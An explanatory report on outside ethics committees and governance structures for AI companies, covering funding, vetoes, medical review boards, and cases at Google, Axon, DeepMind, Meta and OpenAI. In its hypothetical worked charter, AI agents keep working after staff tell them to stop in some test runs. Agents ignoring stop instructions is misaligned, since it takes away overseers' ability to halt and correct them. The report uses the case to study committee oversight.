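A committee needs money for its members, staff and outside experts. Meta's Oversight Board had a budget of about $20 million a year when Schuett and colleagues wrote. A company that funds its committee directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding that covers several years in advance.

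An external ethics committee can find it hard to get the information it needs. The company may withhold a bad result, send it late or bury it in a very long document, sometimes without meaning to. Members can reduce this problem by requesting original records and talking to employees, although whistleblowers' accounts may be too negative and managers' too positive. The committee can also hire a law firm, an auditor or university researchers, which is worth the expense mainly when the company would not have commissioned the same work itself.

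### Advice, a duty to answer, and a veto

A company can ignore an advisory committee's confidential recommendations with almost no consequences. If the committee can publish them, the company risks bad press, angry shareholders and the departure of employees who agree with the committee by ignoring them. Members can also resign in protest, but each can do so only once and then loses access to the company.

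A duty to answer requires the company to respond in public, even if it rejects the advice. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, and the company has a duty to answer its broader recommendations. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, the company responds publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, though it first promised a response within 30 days (Facebook, 2020). The duty puts the company's reasons on record, where employees, journalists and regulators can compare them with what happens later. But a company can take a project much further in 60 days, so an AI committee would also need a standstill, a ban on continuing the project until the company has answered.

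A veto bars the company from proceeding without the committee's consent. It can be permanent or last for a fixed period, and it can cover a whole project or a single step, such as giving an AI agent access to the company's code.

Even a veto has legal limits. Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence for a company that breaks its contract with an external committee is liability under that contract. If the contract sets this at $300 million and the forbidden project earns $4 billion a year, the company would recover the payment in about four weeks. A larger sum would deter it better, but courts may refuse to enforce one that is clearly a punishment. Rights are usually easier to enforce if the company writes them into its certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document) or attaches them to a special class of shares.

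### Objections to binding powers

Directors' legal duties are one obstacle to giving an outside committee binding power. Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Directors who promised always to obey an outside committee might fail in their duty to use their own judgment, and a court might not hold the company to the promise. One solution is to put the committee's power in the certificate, with the shareholders' approval. Schuett and colleagues mention another, which is to let the directors override the committee, perhaps only by the same voting majority that the committee reached. Companies also commonly accept outside limits on their decisions. Loan agreements, for example, often forbid a borrower to sell important assets without the lender's consent.

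Committees can also be slow, which is a serious problem when a rival may launch next week. But they can use quicker procedures for urgent or minor cases. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* reported that the board planned to decide some cases within 48 hours. An AI committee could rarely reach a final decision that fast, because a new training method is much harder to judge than a single post. But it could impose a short hold within two days while it investigates. If the hold expired after a set period, the committee couldn't block a project by failing to decide.

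Critics can object that nobody elects the committee's members, and that the rules protecting them from the company make them hard to remove if their judgment is poor. Members may also be too cautious, because people will blame them for an accident they allowed but probably not for a useful product they delayed. Fixed terms and published reasons for decisions help with these problems. Sandler and Basl also propose auditing the committee regularly, for instance by giving it test cases to review. The company's directors are not accountable to the public either, and they have money at stake.

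A temporary veto, which directors can override in public, answers much of this criticism. It leaves the final decision with the directors, who are legally responsible, but requires them to make it openly after outsiders have examined the evidence. The conflict of interest remains, because the directors may still choose profit. Sandler and Basl suggest that strong powers may suit only sensitive projects with wide effects, a limit that would also make the powers easier for a company to accept.

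### Two models from medicine

Research ethics committees review studies on people before the studies start. In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs), and *IRB Functions and Operations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure for trials of drugs and medical devices.

The researcher first submits a protocol, a detailed plan that explains the experiment and how participants will give consent. A majority of the committee must attend the meeting, including at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific. Under related rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a committee has at least five members, and anyone with a conflict of interest may provide information but not take part in the review.

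The committee can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. Approval takes a majority of the members present. If the committee rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. Hospital or university officials may stop an approved study, but they may not let one go ahead without the committee's approval. After a study begins, the committee reviews it at least once a year and can suspend approval if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

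Data monitoring committees work during a clinical trial and know more about its results than the sponsor paying for it (usually a drug company). Many trials are blinded, which means that patients, doctors and the sponsor do not know who is getting the new drug. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guide from the FDA, the American medicines regulator, explains the committee's role.

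The sponsor, sometimes with the trial's steering committee, appoints clinicians and at least one statistician as members. Apart from their fees, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. Before anyone analyses interim results, the members agree a charter that lists the questions they will consider, the data they will see and the recommendations they can make. A separate statistician then shows them the results for each group in closed meetings. The members can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides.

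This access lets the monitoring committee detect harm that the sponsor can't. Suppose 4,000 older patients join a trial, half on a new painkiller and half on a placebo, and 60 have heart attacks. The sponsor sees only the total and can't tell whether the drug is responsible, because some people of this age would have heart attacks anyway. The committee sees that 42 of the 60 were taking the drug and 18 the placebo, so it can recommend stopping the trial before more patients are harmed.

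The monitoring committee has no veto, but a sponsor that rejected its advice would do so without having seen the results behind it, which would be hard to defend to doctors or the regulator. An AI company's staff, by contrast, see every test result first and can claim to understand the results better than any outsider. An AI committee that could only make recommendations would therefore be easier to overrule than the monitoring committee, which has the same weak formal power but sees results that the sponsor doesn't.

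An ethics committee's power to approve work in advance is closer to what an AI project needs, but the committee's legal test for approval is too narrow. Under American rules, these committees must ignore the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. For a new AI method, those effects may be the main danger. An AI committee would need a broader test, but Sandler and Basl point out that the law does not yet provide adequate standards for one.

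Oversight of fast AI projects could borrow from clinical trial monitoring committees. For short trials, the FDA recommends arrangements such as planned pauses before doctors raise the dose. A developer could likewise pause before giving an AI agent more computing power or wider access. The practice of agreeing the committee's charter early is also useful, because a company that signs the rules before making a discovery does not yet know which profitable project they will delay.

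### A worked charter

Suppose a research group at an AI company finds a training method that lets its agents work alone for three weeks. Earlier agents needed help from a person every few hours. The company expects the method to be worth $4 billion a year, partly from customers and partly from speeding up its own research. It wants to start using the agents internally at once.

The company already has an external committee. The relevant terms of its charter are as follows:

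1. The company must notify the committee within five days if a new method at least doubles the time its systems can work without supervision, or if it expects the method to be worth more than $500 million a year. Any employee may also notify the committee directly.
2. After notice, the company may test the method in an isolated environment but may not sell it, use it in other work or train a larger model with it. This standstill ends when the committee votes, or 40 days after notice if it has not voted.
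3. Within ten days of notice, the company must hand over its test records, including failed and abandoned runs, along with safety staff's notes, plans for using the method, revenue forecasts and any papers sent to directors. Members may question project staff without a manager present, and the company may not punish staff for their answers.
4. The committee has seven members. The company names two, who may not own its shares, and the other five choose their own successors. Four members form a quorum. Four votes can place a hold on the project for up to 60 days. Members may vote remotely but not by proxy.
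5. The company must reply in writing to each finding within 14 days of the vote. Its directors may lift the hold by a two-thirds vote if they give written reasons.
6. Within 30 days of the reply, the committee must publish its decision, its reasons, each member's vote, any dissent and the company's reply. After hearing the company, the committee removes details that would help others copy or misuse the method.
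7. Members serve three-year terms. Five of the other six members may remove a colleague for breaking the code of conduct. Nobody may remove a member because of a vote.

The research group gets its result on day 0, and the company notifies the committee on day 4. The committee receives the documents on day 14. According to the company's summary, the agents finished 94 per cent of their tasks. But in the original records, committee members find three runs out of 200 in which agents kept working after staff told them to stop. An engineer says her manager dismissed these runs as faulty.

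The committee votes on day 30. Four of the five independent members want a hold until the company can stop the agents reliably and has repeated the tests. The fifth thinks better monitoring would be enough, and the company's two nominees agree with him. The hold passes four to three and will last until day 90.

The company has until day 44 to reply. At $4 billion a year, lifting the hold then rather than on day 90 would be worth about $500 million. The directors can still lift it early for the money, but they would have to explain publicly why they went ahead with agents that had ignored instructions to stop.

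The charter bases its notice requirement partly on expected profit because a company has the strongest reason to play down the dangers of a valuable project. This trigger is also harder to avoid than a purely technical one because finance staff produce revenue forecasts for their own purposes. A company could still avoid it by splitting a project into parts worth less than $500 million each. Employees' right to contact the committee directly offers some protection, as long as they know the rule exists.

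The removal rule is stricter than the Oversight Board's, which requires a two-thirds vote of the other members as well as approval from outside the board. Under a two-thirds rule, four of the six other members could remove a colleague, so the company's two nominees would need only two more votes. Requiring five votes means at least three independent members must agree.

### How the voting rule changes the outcome

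If the charter had required five votes for a hold instead of four, the project would have gone ahead on day 30, even though four of the five independent members wanted to stop it. The company's two nominees need only one other member to block a hold under a five-vote rule, but two under a simple majority of the seven members.

It also matters whether the project goes ahead by default. A five-vote rule protects the project if the committee needs five votes to stop it, but restrains the company if the committee needs five votes to approve it. The table applies to a committee where the company's nominees always support the project and the other five members decide independently of each other.

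| Rule | Independent members who must oppose the project to stop it | Chance of stopping it if each has a 60% chance of opposing it | Chance of stopping it if each has an 80% chance of opposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four votes needed for a hold | 4 of 5 | 34% | 74% |
| Five votes needed for a hold | 5 of 5 | 8% | 33% |
| Five votes needed for approval | 3 of 5 | 68% | 94% |

Real members discuss the same evidence and influence each other, so the true chances would differ. But the rule can matter more than a fairly large change in members' opinions. Under the third rule, a committee whose independent members each have a 60 per cent chance of opposing the project is about twice as likely to stop it as a committee under the second rule whose independent members each have an 80 per cent chance of opposing it.

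Absences can have a similar effect. If two independent members miss the vote, the other three cannot reach the required four votes on their own. Three votes would be enough if the rule required only a majority of the five members present. The charter therefore allows remote voting.

Raising the quorum to five would create another problem, because the company's two nominees and one other member could prevent a vote by staying away. The standstill would then run out 40 days after notice, and the company could begin using the method without a decision from the committee.

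## Ethics committees that technology companies have tried

Technology companies have set up or promised outside ethics committees since at least 2014. Most of these committees could only give advice, but the companies differed a good deal in what they let members see and what they let them say publicly.

### Google's advisory council

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It was to consider difficult questions under the company's AI principles, such as the use of facial recognition (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

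Google picked the council's members itself. They included a philosopher, a behavioural economist, a former American deputy secretary of state and the head of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. In a separate document, Google (2019) described the council's role as providing "a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work". Neither document gave members a right to examine particular projects or required the company to respond to their advice.

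Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others in the industry signed a letter objecting to the council's makeup, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports that one member resigned and that the drone executive's presence revived old worries about military work. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The first meeting was due that month, so the members had no real chance to influence a decision.

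A formation committee might have discovered the objections before Google published the names. It could also have defended the choices, including that of a conservative for a council that was supposed to represent a range of views. Google had nobody else to do either. The episode also showed how little protection the members had, since a company that can close a committee within days because of a protest can also close one for criticising a product.

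### Axon's ethics board

Axon sells Tasers (electric stun weapons), body cameras and software to police forces. In 2018 it set up an AI Ethics Board to advise on new products. The board had about a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Board members learned about products that Axon was still considering and published reports on some of them. Axon had committed to consult the board but could reject its advice, and sometimes did.

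In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. The company also heeded the board's objection to a software tool that collected data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. Members who later resigned still credited Axon for both decisions.

The board then spent more than a year on Project ION, a plan to mount Tasers on drones. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. It knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need.

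On 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to install Taser drones and live-streaming surveillance cameras in schools and other public places. Nine board members resigned four days later.

Reports disagree about the size of Axon's AI ethics board and whether the company consulted it. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) counts nine resignations from a board of 13. Nine people signed the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), and the 8–4 vote they describe accounts for 12 members. Their later Policing Project report, *ION Takeaways*, also gives the total as 12.

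The resignation statement is also strong evidence that Axon did not consult the board about using drones in schools. Axon had consulted the board at length about a drone for police officers, but the board had never evaluated the use of drones in schools, and the signatories say that Axon bypassed its commitment to consult them. Members did hear about the announcement shortly before it happened, as their statement that they "pleaded with the company to pull back" shows. But this warning did not amount to consultation, because it left them no time to study the plan or vote on it.

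Axon paused the project within days and said it had only meant to start a conversation. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, called it unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, a law professor who chaired the board, replied that Axon was years away from a working product and had no reason to hurry. He said Smith's public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

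The board's vote had not stopped Axon, but the company paused the project after most of the board publicly resigned. The resignations probably mattered, although many other people were also criticising the plan at the time. In their later report on Project ION, the former members noted that Axon was still pursuing the idea of weaponised drones. In 2023 the company bought a maker of military drones.

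Axon replaced the board with another advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The board's best-known success, the 2019 decision to keep face recognition off Axon's cameras, held for about six years. But the company remained free to reverse that decision, and has since partly done so. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list. Friedman criticised the company for moving ahead without enough public debate.

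### The review panel at DeepMind Health

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, opened a health business in February 2016 and created a panel of nine outsiders at the same time. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, said the company first decided which kinds of expertise it needed, then looked for people with a reputation for integrity who would be willing to "yell at us". He had not known any of them beforehand.

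The company thus chose its own critics, but it gave them unusual freedom. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), members signed no secrecy agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They had their own secretariat, set their own agenda, and were obliged only to publish a report every year. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on outside experts without asking permission. This was a small sum for overseeing a business that handled hospital records, though Suleyman promised more if they needed it. The members were unpaid at first.

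Much of the panel's early work concerned Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to patients who may have acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind patient records for testing the app, and critics argued that this was illegal. The panel commissioned its own legal opinion, which concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the hospital had failed to comply with the law when it supplied the records.

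The panel also hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the physical protection of the data centre. It published the firm's findings in full, including some minor weaknesses. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who chaired the panel, later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow a similar audit. Huppert reports in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that the business said it did not need one because it knew its software was secure.

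These were real investigations, but the panel was formed too late to prevent the problem at the Royal Free. DeepMind had started working with the hospital in July 2015, several months earlier.

The company responded publicly to the panel's criticism in 2017, listing the panel's recommendations alongside the changes it would make (DeepMind Health, 2017). It responded again the next year in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). The panel had asked the company to publish its future contracts with public bodies, and DeepMind put its agreements with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil on its website. It also set up a group of more than 50 patients and carers to advise on its work. The panel said public engagement had changed more than any other area since its first report.

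DeepMind's review panel also agreed to some rule changes in 2018. It concluded that unpaid work was not sustainable as the job grew, so members would receive £6,157 a year. They would also give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The panel's chair and a company representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Paying members a modest fee did little harm, but letting an executive approve every new member could have weakened the panel over time.

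In the same report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could order the health business to break its promises. It recommended finding ways to keep those promises in force despite a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. The report came out in June. In November Google announced that it would absorb the team behind Streams, and the panel ended. DeepMind's medical research stayed with DeepMind. According to Huppert, neither part of the business has used a similar panel since.

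Huppert attributes the closure to the reorganisation. Techzine, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that members and DeepMind had also disagreed about access to information, whether recommendations should bind the company, and how independent DeepMind was from Google. Both explanations may be partly right. Huppert admits that members' freedom to talk limited what they could learn. They had signed no secrecy agreement, so DeepMind could not tell them about plans at Alphabet, presumably including those that ended the panel.

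An AI committee would have the same difficulty. A company will not tell members about an unreleased model if they are free to repeat everything they hear, but a rule of complete secrecy would prevent them from warning the public. The worked charter avoids both problems by letting the committee decide what to redact.

### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for autonomy

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained a promise of much stronger oversight. The two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, according to a person familiar with the deal whose account 9to5Google relayed. The agreement would prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's technology and give an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created.

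As described, these terms gave the board more power than any other committee covered here. But the companies have not published the agreement, and the account of its terms comes from an anonymous source. Nobody outside the companies knows for certain who sat on the board. Its members were rumoured to include DeepMind's three founders, which would mean it was not really an external committee. There is no public record of any decision it made.

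The trigger was also a weakness because somebody would first have to decide that AGI existed, as with the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Until then, Google could use DeepMind's systems in its products and the board would have nothing to control.

DeepMind's founders also spent years trying to get more independence from Google. One idea was to use a legal structure like those of nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), quoting The Wall Street Journal, reports that co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Verge identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. A DeepMind spokesperson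 told The Verge that the company still had "operational autonomy".

These executives share the company's interest in profit, so the council does not address the conflict that made the founders want independence.

In 2026, Google planned to transfer a team of about 90 people who work on responsible AI from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some employees feared that the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

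Google had also agreed that year to let the American defence department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the agreement, resigned. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that something like this would not happen. Neither Google nor DeepMind has shown that any ethics board considered the defence agreement under the terms of the sale.

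### What DeepMind staff asked for in 2026

In May 2026, DeepMind employees in London asked the company to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind, 98 per cent supported the request. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* and Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* both reported that the campaign's demands included an independent ethics oversight body. The employees also wanted an end to military use of Google's AI by the United States and Israel, a right to refuse work on moral grounds, and the return of Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Google made the pledge in 2018 and removed it from its website in February 2025.

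The reports do not describe how the ethics body would work, and Google's published replies do not address the idea. In May a spokesperson said that the company valued "constructive dialogue with employees" and that staff had not yet voted on a union.

Talks about voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November the unions applied for a formal ballot to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British public body that rules on union recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, quotes a union officer as saying that management treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". The company said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. The ballot had still not taken place on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that it would cover 1,200 staff.

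Even if the unions win recognition, they may not get an ethics body. A British employer that has to recognise a union under the statutory procedure must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over who reviews its AI projects. The employees would need to persuade Google to discuss that voluntarily. Their best way to do so may be the "research strikes" they have considered, in which they would stop work that could significantly improve products such as Gemini.

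### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer than the committees at Google, Axon and DeepMind Health. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy advice.

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then the prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta judged the video newsworthy and left it up. In June Meta's Oversight Board overruled that decision, and Meta removed the video. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, which Meta considered but refused to do.

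Meta's refusal to suspend Hun Sen mattered more than the ruling on his video. Many people had already seen the video in the months before Meta removed it, whereas a suspension would have limited what he could post next.

The Oversight Board depends on Meta for information about how the company enforces its rules. In 2021 Facebook, as Meta was then called, asked the board to review Donald Trump's suspension. The company did not mention cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users special treatment when their posts broke the rules, until the board asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. In its decision that May, the board called for more openness about the programme. Facebook replied that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions, but in September The Wall Street Journal reported that it covered millions of users. The board then said that Facebook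 had not been fully forthcoming.

The board also does not control Meta's rules. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised the company for making the changes hastily and without its normal procedure, but it could not reverse them.

At an AI developer, the equivalent of an ethics committee's power over posts might be the power to decide whether a chatbot should have answered a particular question. That could help users, but it would be much less useful if the company could still decide alone whether to train a more dangerous model.

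### Whether oversight serves as cover

Critics often call corporate ethics committees "ethics washing". They argue that a committee of respected people makes a company look responsible while managers go on making the same decisions as before. Some critics also say that a committee does harm, because politicians may put off passing laws if they think somebody is already watching the company.

It is easy to see why people suspect this. Google announced its council with eight impressive biographies and no powers. Yet the other committees did sometimes change what a company did:

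| Company | Advice or rulings the company followed | Advice that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Axon | Keep face recognition off body cameras (until 2025); withdraw a tool that collected social media data | Do not proceed with Taser drones |
| DeepMind Health | Publish hospital contracts; involve patients more | Make public promises binding on future owners and leaders |
| Meta | Remove Hun Sen's video | Suspend Hun Sen's accounts |

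The social media tool is probably the best evidence that committees can change what a company does, because Axon had already developed it and withdrew it after the board objected. Face recognition is a weaker example. In 2019 the technology was still unreliable and San Francisco had just banned its city agencies from using it, so Axon may not have given up much money by waiting.

The companies were less cooperative when advice threatened something their leaders cared about more. Smith wanted to announce the Taser drone, and Alphabet wanted to be free to reorganise its businesses. This is to be expected, because an advisory committee can change managers' minds when they are undecided or have little to lose, but has little power to stop them when a project is important. Its members may do useful work for years and still fail when profit and safety conflict most.

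These cases provide little evidence that committees prevented new laws. Axon's board promoted legislation to control the use of licence plate readers, which the company sold. Huppert supports stronger regulation of technology companies and argues that voluntary oversight should push them to do more than the law requires. These two groups did not help their companies resist regulation, though a less outspoken committee might well have done so.

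The committees were also not very good at protecting the companies' reputations. Google's council brought the company a week of bad press, and some of the harshest criticism of Axon came from its own advisers. Huppert says his panel failed to convince the public that DeepMind Health was trustworthy. Journalists were so used to sanitised reports that they took the panel's modest criticisms as hints of something much worse. A company that only wanted to look good would do better to choose cautious members and make them sign secrecy agreements. Outsiders should therefore be most suspicious of a committee whose members cannot publish criticism.

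This evidence comes from a handful of committees, and they are not a representative sample. Journalists report resignations and closures, but they seldom hear about an engineer who drops a risky idea because she expects the ethics committee to reject it. The record therefore probably understates how often committees succeed. It also leaves out committees that quietly approved harmful projects. Neither committee members nor companies are neutral sources, since most people like to think that their work made a difference, and a company benefits from saying that it listened. These cases are not a sound basis for calculating a success rate, and they don't show that a committee that could judge body cameras could also judge a frontier model.

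Outside evaluators who test AI systems for safety can also be accused of shielding companies from criticism. A developer can mention a respected evaluator in its system card, and readers may take this as approval, even though the evaluator may have had only a week with the model or tested it for only one kind of danger. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism.

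To test this charge, it is more useful to ask what would have happened if the evaluator's results had been bad than whether the evaluator changed the company's decision. A good evaluation of a safe model will not change the decision to release it. At DeepMind Health, the security firm's report would have become public either way, because the panel had hired the firm and the company had no say over publication. If a developer can keep an evaluator's bad results to itself, the public learns much less from a favourable report.

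## Trusts, nonprofit owners and board committees

Google could close its advisory council in nine days because the council existed only with the company's permission. A few AI companies have given overseers a legal right that managers cannot withdraw on their own, usually through a special class of shares. If a company's certificate of incorporation lets a trust elect most of the directors, a chief executive who dislikes the trust's choices can't abolish the trust, and a court can enforce those choices.

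The right to choose directors is a slow way to stop a launch, however, because an owner who objects must persuade or replace the directors, who must then overrule management. The product may already be on sale by then. OpenAI therefore also has a board committee that can act on a single release.

### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

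The cap did little to reduce ordinary conflicts between profit and safety. An investor who hoped to turn $10 million into $200 million had as much reason to want a quick launch as an investor in any other company. The board's control mattered more, because its directors owed their duty to the mission, only a minority of them could hold a financial stake, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. Formally, the directors could dismiss the chief executive or refuse to release a product, regardless of the cost to investors.

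### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Their only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Nobody seriously disputed their legal power to dismiss him.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

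The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024 but not the full report. The firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has given a different account, saying that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In May 2026 jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched recorded testimony from Toner and another former director. Former directors said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

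If Toner is right, the directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive but relied on him to tell them what the company was doing.

The staff and Microsoft made the board's decision unworkable without changing any legal documents. Much of OpenAI's value lay in people who could leave within days for Microsoft, which already had rights to the technology. But the directors had also chosen the most difficult use of their power, dismissing a popular chief executive, with almost no public explanation and no successor the staff would accept. Few engineers would resign because a committee delayed a launch by six weeks, so overseers can probably use a power to hold one release more often than a power to dismiss a chief executive like that.

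### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the plan, the business would have become a typical public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the change in court. OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring in October.

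The new structure has no profit cap. Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the business, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through the size of its stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written consent to sell the business, change its stated mission or create other shares that vote on directors. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that this much oversight by a minority owner was unusual.

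When OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to balance the two. If a delay would cost OpenAI $2 billion in lost sales, its directors are supposed to leave that loss out of a safety decision. They could still argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, which would bring much of the commercial argument back into the decision.

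The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It has four members, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee's concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

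Kolter may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives all the information the company's directors regularly get, and anything else sent to them about AI safety. The company must lend staff to the nonprofit and give it access to research and models, all free of charge. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

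These are good terms for an overseer, but Kolter's right to information mostly covers what reaches the company's board. In June 2026, when on-call staff decided that a suspicious alert did not require stopping a test, he would not automatically have learned of it unless somebody had told the directors.

The attorneys general are entitled to learn more than the public. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit board's committees must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give advance notice of any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. The company reports publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year, but the memorandum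 does not require this report to list the committee's decisions.

Members of the public are not parties to the memorandum, so they must rely on the attorney general to enforce it. California showed some willingness to go to court when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion.

### One board supervising another

The two boards have nearly the same members, which is the weakest part of the arrangement. When Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Both attorneys general had required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, a term also in the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). With less than two months left, OpenAI had not named one. David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined both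 boards in July, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

Most of the people who are supposed to supervise the company's directors are therefore supervising themselves. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

The nonprofit also has a large financial interest in the company. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a 10 per cent fall in its value would leave the nonprofit with about $20 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors may find it hard to ignore such a loss when they consider delaying a product, even though none of the money would go to them.

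### Whether the committee has stopped a release

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee has used its power comes from Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no resistance.

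In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not say when the committee made the two requests. The committee received its present authority in September 2024, so it could have made them at any time in the 20 months before he testified. It is also not known which models were involved, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted.

Later decisions do not settle the question either. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the committee. OpenAI presented its August pause in training as its own decision. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but it is unclear whether anyone had told members about the earlier warnings.

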